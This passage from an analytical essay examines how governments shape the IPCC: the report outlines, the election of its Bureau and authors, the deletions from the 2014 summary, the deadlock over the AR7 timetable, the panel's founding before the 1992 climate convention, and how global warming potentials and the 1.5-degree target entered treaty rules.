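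Membership lets oil exporters object to the panel's findings before publication instead of disputing them from outside, which may explain why they belong. When the panel met in Bangkok in March 2026, Saudi Arabia spoke on almost every item, according to the *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks from inside the room.

The IPCC works by consensus, however, which limits the kind of control any one government has. A determined delegation can delay a decision or have a sentence removed, but it cannot add one that others reject. Most of the evidence for state control is therefore evidence of governments blocking decisions or text.

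### The mandate

Governments agree on the outline of each report before writing begins. Hughes, who interviewed IPCC participants and observed their meetings between 2010 and 2022, found that some delegations use this stage to keep subjects out. During planning for AR5, delegations fought over whether the mitigation report should assess the division of countries into developed and developing, on which many obligations in the climate negotiations depend. Some also tried to remove black carbon, a component of soot that warms the air, from the outline of the physical science report. During planning for AR6, the Chinese and Saudi delegations took care to keep the division of countries from returning.

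This control is hard to notice because readers of a finished report cannot see which questions governments left out of the outline. Governments can also use the outline to add subjects. The AR7 reports will be the first to include chapters on climate finance and on irreversible harm, two subjects that many developing countries consider important.

In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia tried to extend governments' oversight to scientific workshops. The physical science group's progress report included an attached account of a workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, wanted the account deleted, arguing that the panel had never approved the workshop and that the concept was scientifically flawed. The group's co-chair, Xiaoye Zhang, answered that authors should cover a subject when "a mountain of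 evidence" supports it. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, left the account in place and moved on without asking the panel to take note of the report, which is normally a formality. The scientists kept their material, but they can expect resistance to the subject when governments meet to approve the summary.

At the same meeting, governments discussed the panel's rules, which they are supposed to review every five years. Saudi Arabia wanted every decision to require consensus, including procedural ones, and India wanted assessment cycles to last seven years. Many others preferred a few small improvements. The governments could not agree even on how to conduct the review and postponed it, so the lack of consensus blocked those that wanted tighter control.

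### The people

Governments also elect the Bureau. According to leaked American diplomatic cables, the United States lobbied before the AR5 election to make the American scientist Chris Field co-chair of the group on impacts and to keep out an Iranian candidate, Mostafa Jafari. Field got the post after American officials approached at least half a dozen delegations and promised to consider their governments' preferences in return.

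Governments have less control over authors, because the Bureau chooses among the people they nominate. Russia, for example, complained in Bangkok that the selection for AR7 had been unfair to it, and said that the panel must take account of governments' recommendations if it wanted them to trust the reports.

Hughes's main finding is that governments differ greatly in their capacity to use these powers. Only about half of the IPCC's members regularly send anyone to its plenaries, and about a quarter take an active part. At the Busan plenary, where she counted interventions, the countries that spoke most often all had a member on the Bureau. Bureau members attend smaller meetings, where the leadership rehearses decisions, and can bring a government delegate, so both arrive at the plenary well informed.

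The countries that spoke the most had a co-chair and housed a technical support unit. Each unit has five to fifteen staff, who organise the authors, edit the drafts and keep the work on schedule. The developed country that supplies a co-chair pays for the unit and normally houses it near that scientist's office. Britain and the United States each had a co-chair in five of the first six assessments. The co-chair from a developing country gets less help, because the unit mainly serves the co-chair it is housed near.

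The inequality begins much earlier in the process. In an IPCC survey, 90 per cent of developed countries had nominated authors, compared with half of developing countries and former communist economies. Many developing countries also send no comments on the drafts. Hughes argues that they therefore miss the chance to point out gaps, and then arrive at the approval session without knowing the text in detail. An objection carries more weight when the delegate can cite the chapter on which the disputed sentence is based.

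Government control is therefore mostly control by governments that can afford the staff. But governments with fewer staff still have some influence in the approval session, because one persistent delegation can hold up a sentence. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6 per cent of all interventions when governments approved the three AR6 working group summaries. They often supported the authors, and pressed for stronger wording on the 1.5-degree goal and on losses that poor countries cannot avoid.

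The choice of authors can also narrow a report without government instruction. Hughes, Matthew Paterson and two colleagues traced the careers of the roughly 270 people who wrote the 2014 report on mitigation. Paterson writes in *Whose Views?*, a post for the Ottawa research centre CIPS, that many authors who represented developing countries had trained in Britain or the United States. Economists and engineers dominated the team, which included few sociologists, geographers or political scientists. A core of 20 to 30 people, mostly from continental Europe, worked together regularly on large computer models of future emissions.

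Paterson infers that the panel can reach consensus on policy only because its authors have so much in common. He thinks a wider group would produce more useful ideas but would not agree on a report. The study does not establish this, since it shows only where people trained and with whom they worked. An economist with a London doctorate may still disagree with British policy. Paterson says the findings do not undermine the IPCC's general conclusions, such as that the climate is changing. If he is right that the authors are so similar, this also suggests that rich countries have more influence because of their universities and research budgets, which is different from state control. No delegation could remove that advantage by objecting in a plenary.

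### The wording

The best-known case of governments changing a text was in Berlin in April 2014, when they met to approve the summary of that same mitigation report. The authors had grouped countries by income and drawn figures showing how each group's emissions had grown. Delegates removed these figures and the related text from the summary.

The 1992 climate convention sorts countries differently, listing the developed ones and giving them heavier duties. In 2014, governments were negotiating the agreement they would adopt in Paris the next year. Figures arranged by income would have drawn attention to fast-growing emissions in middle-income countries such as China, which the convention treats as developing. A government that approved those figures might later hear them quoted against it.

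Researchers who wrote the report disagreed about what had happened, and *Science* published their competing accounts that July. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of useful information and argued that researchers needed a sounder basis for grouping countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha put more weight on the political implications of any way of presenting the data. On their reading, the delegates were not simply suppressing facts, because a chart by income and a chart of emissions since 1850 suggest different answers about who should cut emissions.

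Both accounts are partly right. The figures were accurate and governments removed them for political reasons, as the state-control view predicts. But no neutral grouping was available, and the governments that objected to the authors' choice had a real reason to. The figures stayed in the full report, but the deletion still mattered because few officials read past the summary. China and Saudi Arabia later took care over the AR6 outline, which probably mattered more because it kept the issue out of the chapters as well.

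### Money and membership

The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, left the panel in January 2026. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reports that this put the budget under significant pressure. But the shortage had begun earlier. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the Bangkok meeting that the panel had been spending more than it received for several years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that at current rates the panel's trust fund would run out by 2028, in the middle of work on AR7.

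The IPCC's agreed budget for 2027 is small, at about 10 million Swiss francs, according to an AFP report in Boursorama, *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*. It pays for volunteer scientists to meet, and the trust fund also covers travel for delegates from developing countries, so a shortage affects the least active members most. Minutes published by the IPCC (2026) show that two co-chairs asked in February whether they could safely plan a meeting of authors for early 2027. By November, scientists working on the reports were warning about the funding and the timetable in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

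Leaving a panel is the clearest way for a government to withdraw the authority it has lent, but a poor way to control the panel's reports. A country outside the panel has no say in the wording of its summaries and cannot delay its decisions. The IPCC kept working without the United States, and in October an American, Ko Barrett, was serving as its interim secretary. Another rich country could easily replace the missing money, although none is obliged to. Governments have more control when they stay in the panel and withhold agreement on the budget, as the dispute over AR7 showed.

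### The dispute over the AR7 timetable

Governments have failed at six plenaries in a row to agree on publication dates for the IPCC's AR7 reports. Setting these dates was routine in earlier cycles. Some governments want all three working group reports ready in time for the second global stocktake, the review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, which is due to conclude at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Others want the reports on impacts and mitigation to appear in 2029.

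Stocktakes happen every five years, while an assessment takes about seven. The panel considered this mismatch in 2017, before AR7, according to Prerna Bomzan of the Third World Network, a group that follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, Bomzan (2026) reports that the panel examined five-year assessments, ten-year assessments with an update halfway, and special reports written for the stocktake. The task group that studied these options ended in deadlock.

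In January 2024, governments meeting in Istanbul approved a general plan for AR7 but left out the dates of the main reports. They tried again to set them in Sofia later that year. In Hangzhou in February 2025, they agreed the outlines but not the dates, and finished more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In Lima that October, they considered a compromise that allowed more time for each stage, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025) found both sides as entrenched as before. They still had no agreed timeline a week later, when Carbon Brief published *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

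By the Bangkok meeting of March 2026, the dispute had become partly about procedure. Skea had left the timetable off the agenda because he saw no sign that anyone would change position. Saudi Arabia, India, Kenya and others who favoured a later date insisted on discussing it immediately. Several governments on the other side preferred to wait because some delegations were absent or had come without instructions. The panel added the timetable to the agenda but reached no decision. Saudi Arabia warned that governments might not approve the next budget without a timetable.

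The Addis Ababa session in October was the last scheduled plenary at which a decision could still put all the reports before the stocktake. Skea had said that publication by the end of 2028 required agreement by the end of 2026, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) records. Delegates reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan sets out:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
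|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The scientists who co-chair the working groups had proposed the first option, and Saudi Arabia and India had proposed the third. The session ran past its scheduled end without agreement, and delegates from small and vulnerable countries had to go home. Skea suspended the meeting on 16 October. The Least Developed Countries group, which wanted the early dates, supported the suspension because it did not want decisions made without broad participation, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

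Governments had also failed to agree on the panel's budget for 2027. The dispute continued into the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November, as Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reported. The suspended session resumed online on 1 December. Early on 4 December, governments approved the 2027 budget and postponed a decision on the timetable until their next plenary, in Singapore in March 2027.

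A French diplomatic source told AFP that Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and their allies had first tried to pass a "partial budget" that would have limited the panel's work. The source said they gave up when a coalition from five continents opposed them and China moved towards the majority. France wanted the early dates, so this is one side's account.

The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments had also postponed funding for some meetings that the main reports depend on, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News.

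By Skea's reckoning, the postponement has already made the early timetable impossible. Governments have still treated it as possible, though, and a deadline that a chair announces before a negotiation may be somewhat flexible.

### The reasons on each side

The case for 2028 is that the assessment would be ready for the stocktake. Without AR7, the stocktake would rely on reports from 2021 and 2022, published before the first calendar year more than 1.5 degrees warmer than pre-industrial times. The Netherlands said in Bangkok that reports that came after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. Before the Addis Ababa meeting, ministers from 35 countries, mostly European and small-island states, wrote that separating UN policy from the IPCC's evidence would undermine the global effort, according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

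Those who want the reports in 2029 give several reasons. The authors were chosen only in August 2025, so an earlier deadline would leave under three years for reports that took longer in the past. Governments would have to review long drafts one after another while preparing for other UN meetings, which is harder for a ministry with two climate specialists than for one with fifty. Many researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish in time for the authors to use their work, or to take leave for unpaid writing. India told the Addis Ababa meeting that its concerns were "not mechanical or logistical" but about whether these scientists could take part properly.

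Russia and India also appeal to the IPCC's independence. Russia wants the panel to work at its own pace, and India says it serves purposes much broader than monitoring one agreement. India added that even if AR7 were ready in time for this stocktake, the next assessment could not be ready for the following stocktake. Rushing the report would therefore not fix the mismatch between the two schedules.

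The argument about inclusion is serious, but it does not clearly favour the later dates. The Least Developed Countries and the small island states have some of the smallest delegations, and most of them want the reports in 2028. Zambia suggested keeping the early dates while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. If workload is the real obstacle, money and better scheduling could reduce it. But promised support may not arrive, especially when the panel is short of funds, and a government that doubts it will has reason to ask for more time.

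The argument about independence is weaker. The scientists in charge proposed finishing in 2028, and Vautard says they based their plan on the expected workload, not the date of the summit. A panel that set its own pace would presumably have followed their plan.

The early dates would also achieve less than their supporters sometimes imply. The technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts and officials go through the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under the co-chairs' plan, only the physical science report would be ready by then, and the other two would be ready for the political negotiations at the end of the year. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three by April, but Skea wrote in a paper for the Addis Ababa meeting that publication before June no longer looked feasible.

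Countries on both sides have interests at stake, but those interests do not settle whether their reasons are good. Saudi Arabia and Russia sell oil and gas and would gain from a weaker stocktake, while governments that want strong climate policy gain if the reports appear just before a summit. Kenya's position is harder to explain this way, because it has no comparable oil industry to protect.

### Why fight over the date?

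One objection to the state-control view is that governments would hardly fight over IPCC reports that made no difference. The reports bind nobody, yet governments have argued for nearly three years about when to publish them and came close to leaving the panel without a budget.

Many governments evidently expect a new IPCC report on mitigation to affect negotiations. They have reason to, because the IPCC's latest reports go into the stocktake as "best available science", and the stocktake is meant to guide countries' next emission targets. Hughes thinks this role probably increased the pressure on governments when they approved the AR6 summaries, since any phrase might later be used to measure collective progress. In her account, governments gained more power over the panel as its reports became more important to the negotiations. On that reading, government control of the IPCC may even be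 a sign that its reports have influence, and is not evidence that they lack it.

But governments may have had other reasons to fight. Some worry that a timetable built around this stocktake could set a precedent for later ones. India said in Bangkok that nobody had seriously considered developing countries' concerns during AR6, and a dispute about dates lets governments air such grievances. Officials also have to review the reports, regardless of what the reports achieve.

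The reply is also little help in deciding whether the panel shapes political authority in the sense that matters here. It suggests that a report can change what governments decide, which is sense (c). Governments gave the reports their place in the stocktake and could take it away. When Skea presented the options in Addis Ababa, he said that authority over the timetable "rests with the Panel", meaning the member governments.

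The stocktake may offer a partial test. If the reports on impacts and mitigation come out in 2029, negotiators will have to rely on AR6 and whatever else they can find. They might demand less of each other, or argue over which numbers to use. If they instead use the UN Environment Programme's annual emissions reports and carry on much as before, the timing of the IPCC's reports will have mattered less than the quarrel over it suggests.

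## Which came first, the panel or the politics: the IPCC and the climate convention, 1985 to 1992

The three views imply different accounts of how the IPCC began. If experts inform authorities that already exist, we would expect scientists to have raised the alarm and governments to have responded. If governments control the panels, we would expect them to have designed this one for purposes they already had. Co-productionists expect no clear order, because they think scientists and states had been changing each other for decades. Participants wrote much of the record, but it is detailed enough to test these expectations.

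### From Villach to Rio

In October 1985, UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of science bodies, held a conference in Villach, Austria, for 89 people from 29 countries. The scientists attended as individuals, not as government representatives. They warned that in the first half of the next century the world could warm by more than it ever had in human history, and they urged scientists and policymakers to start work on possible responses. The US government was not yet paying much attention. The legal scholar Bodansky notes that the American officials at Villach went "without instructions".

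Franz (1997) found that the conference's political conclusions were new, but that its scientific conclusions had not changed significantly from earlier ones. In their history, *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), point to one scientific advance. The Villach report counted the warming effect of gases other than carbon dioxide, which brought forward to about 2030 the date by which all the gases together would have the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. The nearer date probably made it easier to interest politicians.

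Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted to move straight to a treaty. Governments had signed a convention on the ozone layer in Vienna earlier in 1985, and UNEP called for one on climate in a planning document that year, three years before the IPCC existed. After Villach, Tolba wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act.

In July 1986 the sponsors of the Villach conference set up a small expert committee, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. It had no budget, so one member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in late 1987, in Villach and in Bellagio, Italy. The participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1 degrees per decade. In June 1988 a much larger conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

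By then governments had started to set up a different body. In June 1987 the WMO's Executive Council asked its secretary-general to work with UNEP on an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing climate change. The WMO invited governments to join in March 1988, and thirty countries accepted. They elected the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin as chair at the IPCC's first session that November. Bolin also belonged to the advisory group. In December the UN General Assembly endorsed the panel and asked it to suggest elements for a possible climate convention.

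The IPCC approved its first report in August 1990. According to *A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the General Assembly created a negotiating committee for the convention on 11 December, and the committee held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992. The negotiators adopted the text on 9 May 1992, and 154 countries signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June. The convention's objective, as Climate Policy Info Hub quotes it, is to stabilise greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Under the convention, governments created their own Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which connects the IPCC's assessments to the negotiations.

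### Why the United States wanted a panel of governments

The most thorough study of the IPCC's design is Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997), which he published as two journal articles the following year. He used official documents and interviewed Bolin, diplomats and UN advisers. He had worked for the panel as an analyst in 1994 and 1995, so he was not a complete outsider.

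Agrawala corrects a common account of the IPCC's origins by pointing out that the WMO's resolution came a few months before the 1987 workshops and a year before the Toronto conference. Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who attended the workshops, had written in 1989 that their report provided a basis for the Toronto recommendations, which then gave impetus to the IPCC. The campaign for emission cuts and the hot summer of 1988 may have increased interest in the new panel, but they cannot explain the decision to create it.

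That decision came out of an argument inside the US government. A board of federal agencies discussed Tolba's letter during 1986 and could not agree on an answer. The EPA and the State Department supported a convention, though they wanted governments to assess the science together first. Most of the other agencies opposed negotiations, and the White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects that rivalry also motivated the department, which had been running its own climate assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists. Its officials had tried to promote their work at the conference, with limited success.

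An intergovernmental assessment would give the Department of Energy official experts, let opponents of a treaty put off the decision, and let supporters draw more governments into the subject. Hecht and Tirpak write that some agencies wanted to "buy time", while others hoped to repeat the experience with ozone, where a shared assessment had helped to build agreement. Hecht was himself involved, since Agrawala traces one early proposal for the panel to him and his colleagues at the National Climate Program Office. Agrawala also relies on Hecht and Tirpak for much of what he says about the board, so the two accounts are less independent than they look.

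Other governments had reasons to agree. The United States was the UN system's largest funder, and any serious response to climate change would affect energy and land use in every country, so governments wanted to watch the assessment closely. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from dominating climate as he had dominated ozone, and reportedly the WMO did too. Bolin's reason was that many developing countries, as he told a colleague, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. The advisory group could not meet this objection because it had no duty to report to any government. One observer compared its six members to private consultants working for the heads of the three sponsoring organisations.

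As Hughes notes in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, the meteorologist John Zillman instead traces the panel to debate and informal conversations at the WMO's congress in May 1987, and points out that UNEP was more interested in a convention. The two accounts are compatible, because American officials had already sent their position to the WMO's secretariat, and it helped shape the resolution that the congress passed. Tolba's letter started the process, although he had asked for something other than a panel.

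Haas reads the design as an attempt by governments to regain control of an issue that scientists had pushed up the agenda too quickly. Allan (2014), in an annotated bibliography on climate governance, also records the view that governments created the panel to "reassert governmental control". This reading fits the White House and the Department of Energy, but the EPA and the State Department supported the same panel because they wanted a treaty. American officials also settled on the idea before the WMO met in May 1987, so they could have been reacting to Villach but not to the emission targets later proposed at Toronto.

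The case for control is stronger for the panel's first two years. *Origin and Design* (2022) describes how the United States chaired the working group on responses, which also discussed legal measures, and reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. Because governments had no other forum for these arguments, the working group may have had the unintended benefit of keeping such disputes out of the scientific assessment.

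### The climate before the panel

Agrawala explains why governments wanted this kind of panel, but he takes for granted that there was a global climate to assess. Bentley Allan's *Producing the Climate* asks how the climate became something governments could govern. Allan describes three steps by which a thing becomes a governance object. In designation, people pick it out as distinct from everything around it. In translation, they put it into a form that others can use, including officials without scientific training. In problematisation, they present it as a problem that calls for political action.

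Allan concludes that states and scientists together made the climate into such an object. Long before 1988, states paid for much of the geophysics (the study of the earth as a physical system) that the modern idea of climate is based on.

Other histories contain much evidence for this. After the Second World War, military money helped shift weather forecasting from judgement to calculation, and *Origin and Design* identifies the new methods as forerunners of global climate models. Governments also cooperated in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, which became a pattern for later international research.

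The clearest American example is the Nile Blue programme. In the early 1970s the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, took over a climate-modelling project at the Rand Corporation and classified it as secret. According to Hecht and Tirpak, the project appealed for national security reasons. The Soviet Union was planning to divert Arctic rivers, people were discussing a dam across the Bering Strait, and the United States wanted to know what would happen if its rival changed the climate, on purpose or by accident. The researchers used the money to study the effects of warmer seas and dustier air. In 1975 the programme moved to the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research.

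Allan's steps help organise this history, although they overlapped. Modellers designated the climate by treating it as one physical system. Average temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations translated it into numbers that an energy department could use. In 1977 *Energy and Climate*, a US National Academy of Sciences report, raised the question of how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere should contain over the next century or two. Hecht and Tirpak point out that the objective of the 1992 climate convention addressed the same question. The idea of choosing a concentration and holding the atmosphere to it was therefore at least eleven years older than the IPCC.

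Allan also claims that the climate could have taken a bioecological form, which is harder to test. If governments had spent as much on ecology, officials might have thought first about forests, soils and species, and treated temperature as one of several influences on them. But carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere wherever people emit it, so ecologists would have needed some planetary measure too. State funding probably had more effect on which effects of warming scientists studied first than on whether anyone saw a global problem.

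This history supports co-production in sense (a), what counts as governable, better than Miller's argument about a changing definition of climate does. Allan identifies a way that states influenced the science, through research funding, and others can check this against budget records. The history also suggests that the IPCC deserves much less of the credit, because states and scientists had already made climate into a governable object before the panel began its work.

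In 1988 most governments had played no part in producing the scientific picture of the climate, which came from a few rich countries. The panel may have contributed most by spreading that picture to other governments. Agrawala counts 14 countries from outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, at the panel's first plenary, 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. Attendance is weak evidence, though, because governments had another reason to send someone once treaty talks were under way. Also, in many developing countries the IPCC's letters went to the weather service, which often failed to pass them on to the ministries responsible for energy or transport.

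### What the order of events supports

Scientists raised the alarm first. Warrilow (2017), a senior adviser on climate change to the British government from 1988 to 2016, says so and says the same happened with ozone. The sequence from Villach to Tolba's letter supports his account. But the scientists could raise the alarm partly because governments had funded climate models for their own reasons. The warning reached UN officials who wanted a treaty and a divided American government that mostly did not, and neither had a recognised right to act for the whole world.

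The political demand for a treaty therefore came before the panel, and the negotiations came after it. That order fits the state-control view of how the panel was created. Later events fit that view less well, because the American agencies that wanted delay did not get quite what they expected. Hecht and Tirpak write that the IPCC's scientific report "actually triggered" the convention process. Still, negotiations began about five years after Tolba's letter, so those agencies did gain some time.

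On sense (b), who has standing to decide, governments soon took back a role they had given the panel. In October 1989 a small task force, with members from the WMO, UNEP and the IPCC, began turning the panel's ideas into possible treaty measures. Tolba hoped to keep the work informal, as he had with ozone. Developing countries, including Brazil and Mexico, objected, and their objections moved the talks to the General Assembly. They eventually had American support, although many African governments backed the IPCC. From then on the panel supplied information to negotiators it did not choose or direct.

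The panel also had little effect on the convention's most disputed terms. The European Community and the United States had the same IPCC report, but the Community wanted specific targets and dates for cutting emissions, and the United States refused, largely because of economists' estimates of the cost. The Europeans reluctantly accepted a text without binding targets.

### Would there have been a convention without the IPCC?

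Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations until 1993, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. He thought many officials had learned about the problem as members of the panel and had become readier to negotiate. The working group on responses had drafted possible elements of a treaty, which saved time, and Bolin spoke at every session. Agrawala trusts this testimony because Ripert was not a scientist with a stake in the IPCC. But Ripert had helped to run the panel as chair of its committee on developing countries, and he had attended the working group whose contribution he praised.

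Agrawala also considers what else governments could have done, and concludes that something like the IPCC was "an evolutionary necessity". Governments could have negotiated a convention straight after Villach, when the climate science was arguably as strong as the ozone science behind the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the acid rain science behind the 1979 convention on air pollution. But influential governments supported both those treaties before negotiations began, and in 1985 none supported a climate convention. Governments could instead have relied on the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, but it had no money, and the officials who would have to act barely knew what it was doing.

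His evidence shows that a treaty was unlikely in 1985, but not that it would still have been unlikely in 1990 without the panel. Much else had changed by then. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals. In June 1988, during a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate he was 99 per cent certain that the warming of the 1980s was not due to chance. George H. W. Bush promised action on the greenhouse effect in his presidential campaign that autumn, and the environment took up a significant part of the G7 summit statements of 1989 and 1990. Even without the panel, these events might have produced a group of willing governments, though perhaps later and with fewer developing countries.

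Biodiversity offers a rough comparison. Governments also signed a biodiversity convention at Rio, although the subject had no intergovernmental scientific panel then, so environmental treaties evidently do not always need one. Agrawala notes that public and political attention to biodiversity soon faded while climate stayed prominent, and he gives the IPCC part of the credit. The panel may well have helped. But climate policy also threatened the fossil-fuel industry, which spent heavily to oppose it, and a dispute with that much money at stake would probably have stayed in the news anyway.

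The founding period cannot settle whether the panel shaped the politics, because the possible causes developed at the same time and often involved the same people. Bert Bolin edited the scientific review on which the Villach conference based its conclusions, sat on the advisory group, chaired the IPCC and briefed the negotiators. They may have listened to him because the panel's scientific report drew on the work of hundreds of scientists, or because of his personal standing.

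## Whether the panel's numbers become rules

Once the climate convention existed, governments needed numbers to run it. They had to combine emissions of different gases into one total, agree how much warming to tolerate and work out how fast emissions should fall. Some of the IPCC's numbers have since become part of treaty accounts, and judges have used others in deciding what governments must do. For most of these numbers, the record shows who wanted them, who calculated them and who made them binding. The record is seldom that clear for the founding years.

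### Adding methane to carbon dioxide

Tonne for tonne, methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, but it lasts only about 12 years in the air, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. A country that emits both needs an exchange rate to report one total. The usual rate is the global warming potential. Scientists estimate how much heat a tonne of the gas will trap over a chosen period, then divide that by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide will trap over the same period.

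In this case, governments acted before the panel did. Bård Lahn's chapter in *Part V* of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC (2022) traces the metric to the late 1980s, when the United States in particular wanted a treaty on all greenhouse gases. Scientists developed the metric to meet that need. The IPCC's first report gave values for three periods "as candidates for discussion". The treaty's negotiators then invited the panel to supply values, according to a United Nations note from the talks.

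In 1995 the members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) allowed countries to use the 100-year values in their reports, according to the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*. The Kyoto Protocol then required developed countries to use factors that the IPCC had accepted, as slides by the UNFCCC secretariat explain. A draft decision from the Kyoto conference, UNFCCC (1997), specified the values in the IPCC's second report and acknowledged their "inherent and complicated uncertainties".

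Suppose a country releases 10 million tonnes of methane a year. With the second report's factor of 21, its accounts show 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. With the fifth report's factor of 28, they show 280 million. Reported emissions have risen by a third, with nothing changed in the air. The Offset Guide (2019) lists the factors from four reports:

| IPCC report | Methane factor over 100 years | 10 million tonnes of methane count as | Use in treaty reporting |
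|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1996) | 21 | 210 million tonnes | Developed countries, until the switch in 2015 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | 230 million tonnes | Not adopted |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 250 million tonnes | Developed countries, from 2015 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 280 million tonnes | All countries, by the end of 2024 |

The choice of period matters far more than these revisions. Over 20 years the fifth report's factor is 84, so the same methane would count as 840 million tonnes. Over 500 years the third report's factor is 7, which gives 70 million. The right period depends on how much people care about warming in the next few decades compared with warming later, so physics cannot determine it. Countries with many cattle and rice paddies look worse over a short period, and countries that burn a lot of coal look worse over a long one.

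IPCC scientists regarded global warming potential as a questionable simplification, but governments and carbon traders soon treated it as fact. Under Kyoto's offset scheme, a factory that destroyed one tonne of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, could earn credits for 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because that was the conversion factor in the IPCC's second assessment report.

Governments decide when a revised factor takes effect, and they often act slowly. A UNFCCC paper (2004) listed the third report's values while developed countries still had to use the second report's. Those countries moved to the fourth report's values in 2015, under a 2013 UNFCCC decision. At COP27 in 2022, governments told all countries to use the fifth report's values by the end of 2024, although the panel had published newer ones in 2021. Under that decision, governments will consider another update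 by 2028.

If the factor changed during a commitment period, a country could miss its target without emitting any more than before. The Kyoto Protocol therefore applied revised factors only to later periods.

Every country now has to use the panel's estimate for methane in its emissions accounts. Governments made this a requirement, knowing the number was imperfect. A draft from their talks on extending Kyoto, UNFCCC (2011), noted that the IPCC was still assessing the metric's shortcomings. Governments also chose which of the panel's values to use, and the current rule leaves out a separate, slightly higher one for methane from fossil fuels.

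But governments took the factor from the panel's table instead of negotiating one. Under the Paris rules, a country may use other metrics only for supplementary information (UNFCCC 2022). This is good evidence for sense (a), because the panel supplied the unit in which governments measure the problem. Another scientific body could probably have produced a similar table, though, so the case shows less about the value of a permanent body.

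### Two degrees, then one and a half

Politicians also took the lead in setting limits on warming. The 1992 convention directed governments to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no threshold for danger. The European Union settled on 2 degrees in 1996 and promoted that limit until the convention's members formally adopted it in 2010. IPCC reports never endorsed a limit, but the EU believed it was following the science. People often took the figure for a scientific finding, though most researchers regard it as a political choice.

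The panel made a temperature limit seem natural. From its third report onwards, it increasingly arranged the risks of climate change by degrees of warming. Developing countries and activists who thought 2 degrees unsafe asked the panel and the negotiators to consider 1 or 1.5 degrees, rather than a different kind of goal.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Researchers had published few studies of how to stay within that limit, so the request helped prompt the research that the panel then assessed.

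The report came out in October 2018. In the scenarios that kept warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. (At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.) In the Paris Agreement, governments had agreed only to aim for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The panel supplied a much more demanding timetable for the goal they had chosen.

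Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, although delegates had already approved its summary line by line. Because the summit worked by consensus, the majority could not overrule them, and the final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion". The four governments were evidently willing to let the IPCC publish the findings but not to give them more weight in the negotiations.

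Some governments had at first kept the panel's timetable out of UN climate decisions, but in the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees required cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. The pact did not oblige any particular country to make that cut, but it gave everyone a standard for judging countries' combined pledges. The United States had elected a new president by then, so the agreement may owe as much to that election as to the panel's report.

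### The carbon budget

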